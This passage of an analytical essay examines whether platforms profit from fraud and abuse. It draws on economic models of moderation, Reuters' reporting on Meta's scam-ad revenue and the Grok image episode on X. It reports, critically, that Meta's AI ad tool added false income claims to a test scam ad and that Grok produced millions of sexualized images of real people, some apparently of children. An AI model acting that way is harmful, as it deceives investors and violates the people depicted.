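They also find that a platform may screen too much if it has to pay for all the harm its customers can't cover. This result depends on counting the harmful firms' own profits as a benefit to society. Counting those profits is reasonable when a company sells shoddy hoverboards, but rather odd when it commits fraud, for example by selling shares in a fund that doesn't exist.

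Users can protect themselves better when they have to agree to a purchase. In Hua and Spier's version for online shops, buyers pay less when they expect trouble, and the platform's income falls with the price. If buyers can see how hard the platform screens and take all the harm into account, the platform has enough reason to screen without any liability. Real buyers know less. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimate that fake reviews on Amazon shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harm Amazon itself, though they also identify limits on a platform's incentive to police the reviews. The harm to Amazon counts against the simplest version of premise 2, in which fraud is always profitable for the platform that hosts it.

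### Mistakes, and fraudsters who adapt

Min Chen, Abhishek Ray and Subodha Kumar studied click fraud, in which the owner of a website fakes clicks on the ads it displays. This harms advertisers, who pay for the clicks, while the ad network takes a share. George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) reports that, in the researchers' model, the network sometimes does best by tightening detection while paying websites more. Tighter detection inevitably catches some honest websites, and the higher payments persuade them to stay. In the threshold formula, the network spends money to reduce g so that it can be strict.

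They also found that purging fraudulent websites can backfire. The network may relax its detection once fewer of them are left, and the remaining sites may then commit much more fraud. So it would be a mistake to judge a company by how many accounts it closed last year without knowing whether it changed its detection threshold afterwards.

Even a constant threshold can let through more fraud over time. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, interviewed experts about fraudulent advertising, who said that fraudsters continually change their tactics and have begun to use generative AI tools that are hard to detect. If the software doesn't keep up, it will give newer frauds lower scores, and more of them will fall below the same 95% threshold.

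Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, built a model around this problem. They studied disinformation, but the incentives are similar: the harm falls on other people, while prevention costs the platform money and advertising revenue. They proved that no penalty tied to a fixed rule, however large, can induce the best level of effort, because the platform can meet the rule with less and less work as its adversaries learn to get around it. (This complicates the use of fines to raise L.)

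Another approach puts the cost on the advertiser. A standard auction gives the ad spot to whoever values it most, regardless of how the ad affects anyone else. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) propose auditing some of the bidders and penalizing those whose ads do harm. Harmful advertisers then stay away, and the others have no reason to bid differently. The invented fund made roughly $30,000 after paying for its ads. If the platform audited one campaign in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 to deter the fraudster. A penalty that large works only on people who can be made to pay it, which is the problem Hua and Spier began with.

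### How removing posts can enlarge the audience

A platform that doesn't fear lawsuits may still remove harmful content to avoid losing its audience. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models a social platform that removes posts purely for profit. The model covers user posts, not paid ads, so it applies to fraud only by analogy. But it shows when enforcement is profitable and why an advertising business might not want better detection.

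Imagine users spread evenly along a scale of extremeness from 0 to 1. A user at point x gets a benefit of αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting more. Everyone also gets a benefit v from reading, reduced by every post more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cutoff, y, and removes everything above it. Users above the cutoff leave, because being silenced bothers them more than reading pleases them. The benefit to a user at or below the cutoff is:

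U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Users stay if this isn't negative. The mildest users are the first to go, since they get the least from posting and find the most to dislike. Setting U(x) to zero gives the position of the mildest user who stays:

m = √(α² + y² − 2v) − α

If y is below √(2v), nobody below the cutoff leaves and m is zero. With ζ as the advertising revenue per user, the platform earns:

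advertising revenue = ζ(y − m)

The platform can't change ζ in this model, so it tries to maximize its audience. Lowering the cutoff loses extreme users and wins back mild ones. The table shows the audience as a share of all potential users when v is 0.32.

| Cutoff (y) | Audience if posting value (α) is 0.5 | Audience if posting value (α) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no moderation) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
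| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a posting value of 0.5, an unmoderated platform loses the mildest 28% of users. A cutoff of 0.8 drives out the most extreme 20% but brings all the mild ones back, so the audience grows from 0.72 to 0.80 and advertising revenue rises by 11%. With a posting value of 0.9, only 18% of users stay away from the unmoderated platform, so losing 20% to recover them would shrink the audience. In general, the platform moderates if the posting value α is less than √(2v), which is 0.8 here, or roughly when people come mainly to read.

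### Advertising, subscriptions and the value of better detection

A subscription platform can make up for a smaller audience by charging more. In the case just described, with a posting value of 0.5, Liu and colleagues' formulas imply that it wouldn't moderate at all, while the advertising platform would moderate the same people. The subscription platform would set a fee of about 0.38 and keep only the most extreme third of users, who enjoy posting enough to pay.

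With a posting value of 0.2, both kinds of platform moderate. The subscription platform removes everything above 0.46, while the advertising platform removes only what is above 0.80. The cutoff that would give users the greatest total benefit is about 0.67, so the advertising platform is too lenient and the subscription platform too strict. Liu and colleagues found that, in general, an advertising platform is more likely to moderate at all, but a subscription platform is stricter when it does.

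Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with the published rules of 103 social media platforms. Only two had no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. Liu and colleagues don't regard the comparison as conclusive, and published rules are weak evidence of enforcement.

Advertising looks worst as a revenue model when a platform decides how accurate its detection software should be. Liu and colleagues assume that this software sometimes misses posts it should remove and sometimes removes posts it should keep. In their model, if cost is ignored, a subscription platform always wants perfect software, because more users join and each will pay more. An advertising platform may prefer imperfect software even when perfect software is free.

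An advertising platform can do best with software that is good but not perfect, because it earns as much from the most extreme user as from anyone else. In one example, that user gains 0.25 from reading and 0.20 from a post that stays up, and loses 0.30 from a post that comes down. Perfect software removes all of this user's posts, leaving a benefit of −0.05, so the user quits. If the software catches only 90% of them, the benefit rises to exactly zero and the user stays, and if it catches fewer, the benefit is positive. Beyond some point, though, poorer software drives away too many mild users to be worth it. This result holds only when users don't mind removal very much. If they hate it, an advertising platform also does best with perfect software, because wrongful removals then drive away too many mild users.

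It would be a stretch to conclude that Google or Meta deliberately keeps its fraud filters weak, because scam ads differ from the offensive posts in the model. Users notice an offensive post at once and may leave because of it, but a convincing scam looks like a bargain until the money is gone. Fraudsters also pay the platform directly, which no user does in the advertising version of the model. Both differences make leniency more attractive than it is in the model, but fines and lawsuits, which the model leaves out, make it less attractive.

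Some AI companies, such as OpenAI, sell both ads and subscriptions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyzes this mix and points out that improving the ad-supported plan can reduce what subscribers will pay for the ad-free one. The same logic could apply to fraud. If scam ads make the free version unpleasant, some users will pay to avoid them, and the company will earn money from both the scammers and those users.

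### Advertisers who don't want to appear beside harmful content

Liu and colleagues assume that advertisers pay the same for each user whatever content the platform carries. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, instead assume that advertisers lose reputation when a platform carries unsafe content. Stricter moderation therefore makes the platform more attractive to advertisers, which Madio and Quinn call the brand-safety effect. Moderation also changes the size of the audience, which they call the eyeball effect. Both effects favor moderation if users also dislike the unsafe content, but if users enjoy it, the platform has to choose between pleasing them and pleasing advertisers.

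The platform removes nothing when an advertiser would lose less from damage to its reputation than it would gain in revenue from the extra viewers that unsafe content attracts. This happens when users like the content a lot and advertisers don't much mind it. When advertisers are easily put off and users hardly care either way, the platform can remove more than is good for society.

Madio and Quinn also find that fiercer competition for users tends to make platforms more lenient. A tax on advertising revenue reduces moderation in their analysis, because platforms moderate partly to earn that revenue. Advertising therefore gives platforms a reason both to remove harmful content and to tolerate it.

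Advertisers have put pressure on platforms in some famous cases. YouTube tightened its rules after major brands left in the "Adpocalypse". When Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022 and planned to relax its moderation, GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising, classified it as high-risk, and several luxury brands stopped buying ads. The pressure may not last, though. The average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). Revenue may have recovered less than the price did, because the average price doesn't show how many ads the company sold. Advertisers also can't object to misinformation they haven't noticed, and research cited in the paper shows that they are often unaware of it near their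 ads.

Scam ads are a less obvious threat to a brand than hate speech. Madio and Quinn deliberately exclude plainly unlawful content, and the advertisers they consider are all respectable. A bank might well dislike appearing next to a fake fund, but it might mind more that the fund is outbidding it for ad space.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether people use a platform more or less when toxic content is hidden. The 742 participants, mostly recruited through ads on Twitter, installed a browser extension. For two weeks, it only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them. It hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which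 was about 7% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown that group.

The participants who saw less toxicity spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of about 9%. They also saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Time on YouTube fell by about 7%, while time on Twitter didn't change significantly. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that reduced toxicity when its competitors didn't would therefore lose some of its audience to them.

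Lost advertising revenue came to an estimated $440 across all users over the six weeks, or at most about a dollar per user, but that would add up on a platform with three billion users. To make up for showing 27% fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge 37% more for each one. Advertisers seem unlikely to pay that much more for a politer Facebook.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments. There were also signs that they wanted more money to read further hateful posts, though not posts that only contained swearing. So a company that judges success by clicks may count toxic posts as a success even when its users dislike them.

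The experiment supports premise 2, but it leaves out two ways moderation might increase profits. In Liu and colleagues' model, a cleaner platform wins back people who had left, which a study of existing users can't detect. In Madio and Quinn's model, advertisers pay more for a safer platform, but the advertisers in the experiment didn't know that anything had changed. The participants' own posts became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If everyone's posts improved similarly, the effects on a whole platform could differ from those on a few hundred users.

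Other experiments are more encouraging. Madio and Quinn summarize two earlier Twitter experiments by Rafael Jiménez-Durán, which found that moderating hate speech had no significant effect on how much users valued the platform. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Some participants got a feed that ranked posts by expected engagement, while others got one that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower. People given the second feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the survey on toxic posts suggests that a platform's revenue doesn't always rise and fall with users' enjoyment.

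None of these experiments removed scam ads, so it's risky to apply their numbers to scams. A hateful post earns money for a platform indirectly, by keeping people around to see ads. A scam ad earns money directly, but where honest advertisers are waiting to buy the same slot, removing scams could be much cheaper than removing toxicity.

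## Scam advertising at Meta

The fullest evidence on what a developer earns from misuse, and on how it weighs that revenue, comes from internal Meta documents. Reuters described them in November and December 2025. Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written them over the previous four years. The Reuters series, by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes website has the corrected text with Meta's replies.

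Someone chose which documents to leak, and reporters chose which to quote. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He may be right, but selection doesn't affect whether Meta's staff wrote down a particular revenue estimate or limit on losses. It does make it harder to judge how often managers put revenue first, because a memo in which they gave up $500 million to stop a fraud would be less likely to reach a reporter.

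### What prohibited ads bring in

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company calls this "violating revenue", and it includes money from fraud, illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. The technology newsletter Platformer got a similar answer for its article *Meta has a scam problem*. It was told that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, which could mean 9% or 1%.

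Meta's staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads alone, which show clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly 4% of the company's $164.5 billion revenue for 2024. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion of these ads a day, or about four for each daily user of Meta's platforms.

If both estimates are right, Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand views of these ads, a small fraction of the $30 in the earlier invented example. So the revenue comes from a great many cheap ads. How much Meta would lose by removing them depends on how many honest advertisers would take the scammers' place, so it can't be inferred from the low price.

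Premise 1, that the company earns money from misuse through a layer it owns, holds despite Meta's objections. Even if the true figure were half the estimated $7 billion, it would be large. But the estimates are of revenue, before any refunds or the cost of running the ads, and they cover every kind of misuse. Reuters does not report how many of the ads involved AI, let alone Meta's AI.

Meta has also told investors in public filings that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue" and might do so materially in the future. Companies typically list every risk they can identify in such filings, so the statement is weak evidence of the size of the loss. However, it comes from Meta itself and does not depend on the leak.

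### Bans, strikes and valued customers

Meta's rule of banning an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud is hard to interpret, for the reasons given earlier, but comparing it with Meta's enforcement against ordinary content helps a little. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the precision of that enforcement, the share of actions that are correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve is a mistake. If Meta's fraud scores are accurate, a 95% threshold means that at most one advertiser ban in twenty is wrongful. Advertisers therefore seem to get more benefit of the doubt than ordinary users. Money could explain the difference, but so could the severity of the penalty, since a ban ends an advertiser's business on the platform and a removal usually affects only one of a user's posts.

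The documents on strikes are more directly relevant to premise 3, that the people who decide on enforcement take the revenue into account. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. Reuters printed no specific reply from Meta on this point.

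A fair test of this apparent favoritism towards big spenders would compare strikes per ad. An advertiser that runs a thousand times as many ads will also attract more mistaken flags, and 500 strikes could be a tiny share of its ads.

Reuters reported that in 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology broke its rules against deceptive practices. The company was among Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide, comparable to BMW and American Express. Meta at first kept it as a customer and charged it more for its ads. Meta says it later cut ties but has not said when. Reuters tried to visit the firm's listed headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

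Advertising revenue does not explain all of Meta's leniency. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Nobody pays Meta to send a message, so it gave up no ad sales by acting on these reports. But handling them costs money, and Meta was cutting costs. It laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers because virtual reality and AI needed so much capacity. Stone said that Meta has since substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads.

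That order about computers is one of the few links in the documents between weak enforcement and AI development. It involves a different conflict from the one over ad revenue, and an AI developer with no advertising business could face it too.

Meta's priorities in 2022 also fit the economic models of brand safety. Staff classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and a bad experience for users, but concentrated on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands. Those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers, which could reduce engagement and revenue. A fake investment fund that impersonated no one well known would have upset only the people who lost money.

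Meta's policies did not cover some scams. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. According to an internal presentation, the rest broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter. These included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies that the advertisers falsely claimed to represent.

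### The limit on lost revenue

In February 2025 the manager in charge of vetting questionable advertisers urged colleagues to be cautious and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails." During the first half of that year, the team was not to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The figure included lost revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

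How tight the guardrail was depends on what Meta counted as a cost. Meta estimated that scam ads carrying "higher legal risk" earned it $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had to count all the spending lost from banned advertisers, it could remove less than 4% of that amount. If it counted only the net loss after honest advertisers filled the space, and that loss was a sixth of the scammers' spending, as in the earlier hypothetical auction, it could remove about $810 million of scam ads, or 23%.

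Other figures suggest that either the limit was flexible or Meta used the more generous way of counting. Earlier in 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together had been bringing in $67 million a month. At that rate, their removal alone would have used up the $135 million in about two months. This isn't conclusive, because Reuters doesn't say which half of the year Meta removed them in, but it makes Stone's account more plausible.

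Meta had also set itself reduction targets that would have been very hard to meet under a strict cap. After executives presented a plan to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. But Meta's revenue is growing so fast that the smaller share may be nearly as much money. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, 5.8% of revenue would be about $14 billion a year, compared with $16 billion in 2024.

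Even a soft limit supports premise 3, because a manager was citing a revenue figure to the team that decided on enforcement. Determining how many scam ads stayed up because of the guardrail would require a list of the actions the team considered and dropped.

The executives planned to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion from riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Another document put the expected penalties at up to $1 billion. According to Reuters, the November document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more. Stone denied that this was company policy.

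Meta removed more than 134 million scam ads in only part of 2025. The threshold formula implies that it should have blocked no ads if fines were its only cost and no honest advertiser replaced the scammers. Something other than fines must therefore also have mattered, such as the loyalty of users and honest advertisers or the wishes of Meta's staff.

Rob Leathern, who worked on these problems at Facebook until 2020, argued in an interview that when people stop trusting ads, the ads work less well for every advertiser (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). However, according to an internal memo cited by Horwitz, users distrusted Meta but kept logging in (Rijo, 2026, *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*). Meta's quarterly ad revenue had meanwhile risen 27% to $59.36 billion. Leathern's warning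 could still come true, but so far users' distrust has cost Meta very little money.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how far it can reduce banned advertising. Chinese citizens can't use Facebook or Instagram, but Chinese companies spent $18.4 billion in 2024 advertising on them to people abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special anti-fraud team, and the share fell by about half within six months, but Meta then disbanded the team.

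| Period | Prohibited ads as a share of Meta's revenue from China | What Meta was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the crackdown | 19% | Ordinary enforcement |
| Second half of 2024 | 9% | Special team with stronger tools |
| Mid-2025 | About 16% | Team disbanded |

A late-2024 document attributed the pause in the team's work to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband, and that Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus quotes Stone as saying that the teams had doubled their reduction goal.

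The fall from 19% to 9% is hard to explain except as the effect of enforcement, and it undermines the defense that Meta could not control this level of fraud. The later rise is weaker evidence because no comparable country kept its special team to provide a comparison. Fraudsters may also have adapted, as Khan and Wright's model would predict, in which case some of the gain would have faded anyway.

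Meta also changed several things at once. It lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. The newly approved agencies were bringing in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's safety rules. That is a dreadful record, but $120 million is less than 1% of the Chinese revenue, while the prohibited share rose by seven percentage points. Unless these agencies grew enormously, they can't account for most of the rise. (Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024, which Stone put down to the agencies' misconduct.)

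The ten percentage points of Chinese revenue at stake in the crackdown come to about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 volumes. This is roughly 1.1% of Meta's total revenue, or seven times the proportion allowed under the 2025 guardrail. Honest advertisers would have replaced some of that revenue, and Reuters doesn't report how much Meta lost.

By February 2025 Meta's managers had stopped trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and aimed instead to hold China's share of global harm steady. Stone said Meta did this to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide. That policy is reasonable if those harms come from elsewhere, but Meta's own staff had found that about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China.

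An exchange from May 2025 is the clearest evidence for premise 3 in the series. Staff had found 800 Chinese accounts that generated $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts that Meta specially protected because they belonged to its partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big partners that controlled them. A colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing only a small portion of the accounts, responsible for $2.8 million of the prohibited ads, and first wanted to confirm that the colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object.

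Stone said that the figures in the document were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Stone's reply doesn't address the reason the employee wrote down. Still, this is a single exchange, and the person who answered may not have had the final say.

Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, reported that Meta's own conduct and policies were encouraging corruption in the Chinese ad market. The consultancy also found that TikTok was stricter and said that Google required thorough identity checks. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded from fraudsters' online discussions that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

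Google's example complicates the argument against vertical integration. Google develops its own AI and owns an even larger advertising business, yet Meta's staff and consultants thought Google was stricter about scam ads. Google may be hurt less by losing a bad advertiser because it has more income from other sources, and it may also be better run.

### Penalty bids

Meta began charging suspected fraudsters higher ad rates in 2024, which it calls "penalty bids" in its documents. It doesn't publish the formula for these rates.

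Suppose an honest advertiser bids $10 for an ad spot, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. The platform divides every suspected scammer's bid by 1.3 before comparing it with the others. A suspect who bids $12 counts as bidding $9.23 and loses. One who bids $15 counts as bidding $11.54 and still wins, but has to pay $13, because $13 divided by 1.3 matches the honest advertiser's $10.

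| Suspect's bid | Result without a penalty | Bid after dividing by 1.3 | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Suspect wins and pays $10 | $9.23 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $9.23 |
| $15 | Suspect wins and pays $10 | $11.54 | Suspect wins and pays $13 |

The platform loses 77 cents when the penalty keeps a suspect out and gains $3 when it doesn't. In this two-bidder auction, it would profit from the penalty if more than about a fifth of suspects were willing to pay $15. Different bids or a smaller penalty would change that threshold, so the design alone doesn't show whether penalty bids reduce or increase the platform's profit.

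Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that charging suspected scammers more for ads was meant to make them less competitive. He said tests in the months after the launch showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in total ad revenue. The internal documents are broadly consistent with this. They describe fewer scam ads and higher income from each one that remained, which offset part of the lost revenue. Neither Stone nor the documents quoted by Reuters give the size of the decline in scams, and user reports are an imperfect measure of it.

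The penalty bid program therefore seems to have cost Meta money overall, which the popular description of it as a tax that Meta collects on fraud leaves out. The problem is that the surcharge makes banning a suspect more expensive relative to tolerating one. If a second honest advertiser in the example bids $9, and the platform bans the $15 suspect, the first honest advertiser wins and pays $9. The ban costs the platform $1 without penalty bids and $4 with them, because the surcharge raises what the suspect would have paid from $10 to $13. Hua and Spier made the same point about surcharges in general.

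The penalty also doesn't necessarily drive out the worst advertisers. A fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim can afford a few extra dollars per ad more easily than a small shop wrongly suspected of fraud. The suspected advertisers who keep winning ad auctions may well include those who take the most from each victim.

The County of Santa Clara alleges in its lawsuit that the flood of scam bidders drives up prices for legitimate advertisers. The county's reasoning holds in the example, where the honest winner pays $9.23 when the suspect bidding $12 takes part and $9 when the platform has banned it. The price is higher because the platform admits the suspect to the auction. The penalty helps the honest advertiser, who would have lost without it.

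### An AI tool improves a dubious ad

Most of Reuters' findings concern ads that people could have made without AI. The exception is a test Horwitz ran in November 2025, which involved Meta's own model as well as its ad auction.

Horwitz designed ads to test Meta's ban on get-rich-quick schemes. The ads asked viewers whether they would like to earn 10% a week on their money, an annual return of more than 14,000%. Lawyers checked the wording, and Horwitz used a real name, placed the ads through agencies that Meta listed as partners, and took nobody's money.

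Before the ads ran, Meta's Advantage+ tool offered ten AI-written variants. Some had new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One opened with "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta's software suggested that Horwitz approve all ten. The platform would then test them and direct the money to whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, partly because Reuters bars its reporters from making false statements.

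The original ad only asked a question, but the tool added a promise of steady income and a claim about a "proven system" that did not exist. A human copywriter who added these claims to an ad for a stranger's investment scheme would be expected to justify them.

Meta then approved the original ads, which began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. After four days they had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who wrote that such returns were too good to be true. Meta deleted its partner directory after Reuters presented its findings, and Stone said the program was under review.

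Meta therefore missed both of its chances to stop the scheme, in the writing tool and in the auction. The test was one small campaign costing about $300, so it can't show how often Advantage+ makes scams more persuasive. It also doesn't establish that ad revenue caused the failure. The tool may have lacked a check for implausible investment claims, which would be a failure of competence. But Meta had an incentive to leave the check out, since the tool is meant to make ads perform better and Meta earns more when they do. A similar test of a chatbot from a developer with no ad business would help distinguish between the two explanations.

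### Meta's defense and its newer figures

Meta's general defense is that fraud harms its business. Stone told Reuters that "we aggressively fight fraud and scams" because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta don't want them. In *Scams Are Bad for Business* (December 2025), Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

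These removal counts can rise because enforcement has improved or because there is more fraud to remove. We also can't compare the 159 million ads removed in a year with the 15 billion shown in a day, since the second figure counts views and one ad can have thousands. Platformer notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but comparing that figure with Meta's is unreliable for the same reasons and because Google sells more advertising.

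The 92% figure covers only ads that Meta eventually removed, so ads that nobody caught don't lower it. The remaining 8% would be about 13 million ads, and one small organization may have prompted the removal of a good part of them. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian center that studies disinformation, led to the removal of an estimated 5.9 million ads in 2025. The two counts may not be comparable, because Debunk.org's estimate includes ads for illegal gambling and is based on the number of pages taken down. Still, it suggests that Meta left many ads for outsiders to find.

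User reports are a better measure in principle because they reflect what people see. But people may report less when their reports lead to no action, and Meta's staff found in 2023 that this was true of nearly all valid reports about scam messages. More convincing fakes would also reduce reports, because victims can't report scams they don't recognize.

The most useful figure would be the share of ad views that go to scams, estimated from a random sample. Meta publishes such estimates for other content, such as nudity and sexual activity, whose prevalence on Facebook it put at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The overview of its enforcement report has no such estimate for scam ads, although Meta promised in March 2026 to make its fraud data more comprehensive. In February, the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of members of the US Congress, had asked Meta for its spending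 on scam prevention, the number of people working on it and its response rate to complaints since 2020.

Meta has made its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, a less reliable guide to how many scam ads it runs. When Japanese regulators used the library to look for scams, Meta's staff worked out which terms people searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. Each deletion does remove an ad, but if staff clean up the searches that regulators are likely to run, those searches no longer indicate how many scams remain elsewhere.

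Meta has also promised to check the identity of more advertisers. Meta (2026) said in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the target wasn't 100%, the company said that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Its staff had also worried internally about the cost. Because the target is a share of revenue, Meta could meet it and still leave many small advertisers unverified.

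Governments have not accepted these assurances. In October 2026, Rhode Island joined other governments in suing Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) cites millions of scam ads with billions of views in the EU, weak detection of fake accounts that post them in bulk, and inadequate tools for reporting the ads. It also criticizes Meta for not properly assessing ads that use AI to impersonate public figures.

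Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million ads and 16 million scam-related accounts it had removed, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $12 billion, far more than the $1 billion Meta's staff had once anticipated.

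The Commission drew on Meta's replies and on complaints passed on by national regulators, so its case doesn't depend on the leaked documents. It observed that the risk from scam ads had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. By Meta's count, user reports of scam ads fell by more than half over a period that overlaps with those assessments.

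## Grok subscriptions and app-store commissions

Subscriptions and app stores earn money from misuse less directly than ads do. In one 2026 case, companies that Elon Musk controls built the model, ran the platform where people posted the images, and sold the subscription. In another that year, Apple and Google took a commission on other developers' nudify apps.

### Sixteen days of images on X

On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a Grok feature that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes, according to The Independent. Grok posted the results publicly on X. On January 9, X limited image generation there to paying subscribers. On January 14, it stopped everyone, subscribers included, from editing real people into revealing clothing. (X then belonged to xAI, which SpaceX bought in February.)

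The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. About 23,000 of those 3 million appeared to show children.

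The Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves. The New York Times (2026) counted more cautiously and included only images of women, but still found 1.8 million over nine days, an average of 200,000 a day.

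Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that Musk claimed to be aware of "literally zero" cases in which Grok had made a naked image of a minor. His statement doesn't answer the complaint, though it is consistent with the Center's figure, because that figure includes images of children in bikinis.

X was also slow to delete what Grok had posted. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still up, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Deleting them would have cost X no subscription revenue, so understaffing is a more plausible explanation than a wish to profit from the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Employing so few people saves a company money whether or not it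 also earns money from the images.

### A charge for abuse, or a way to identify users

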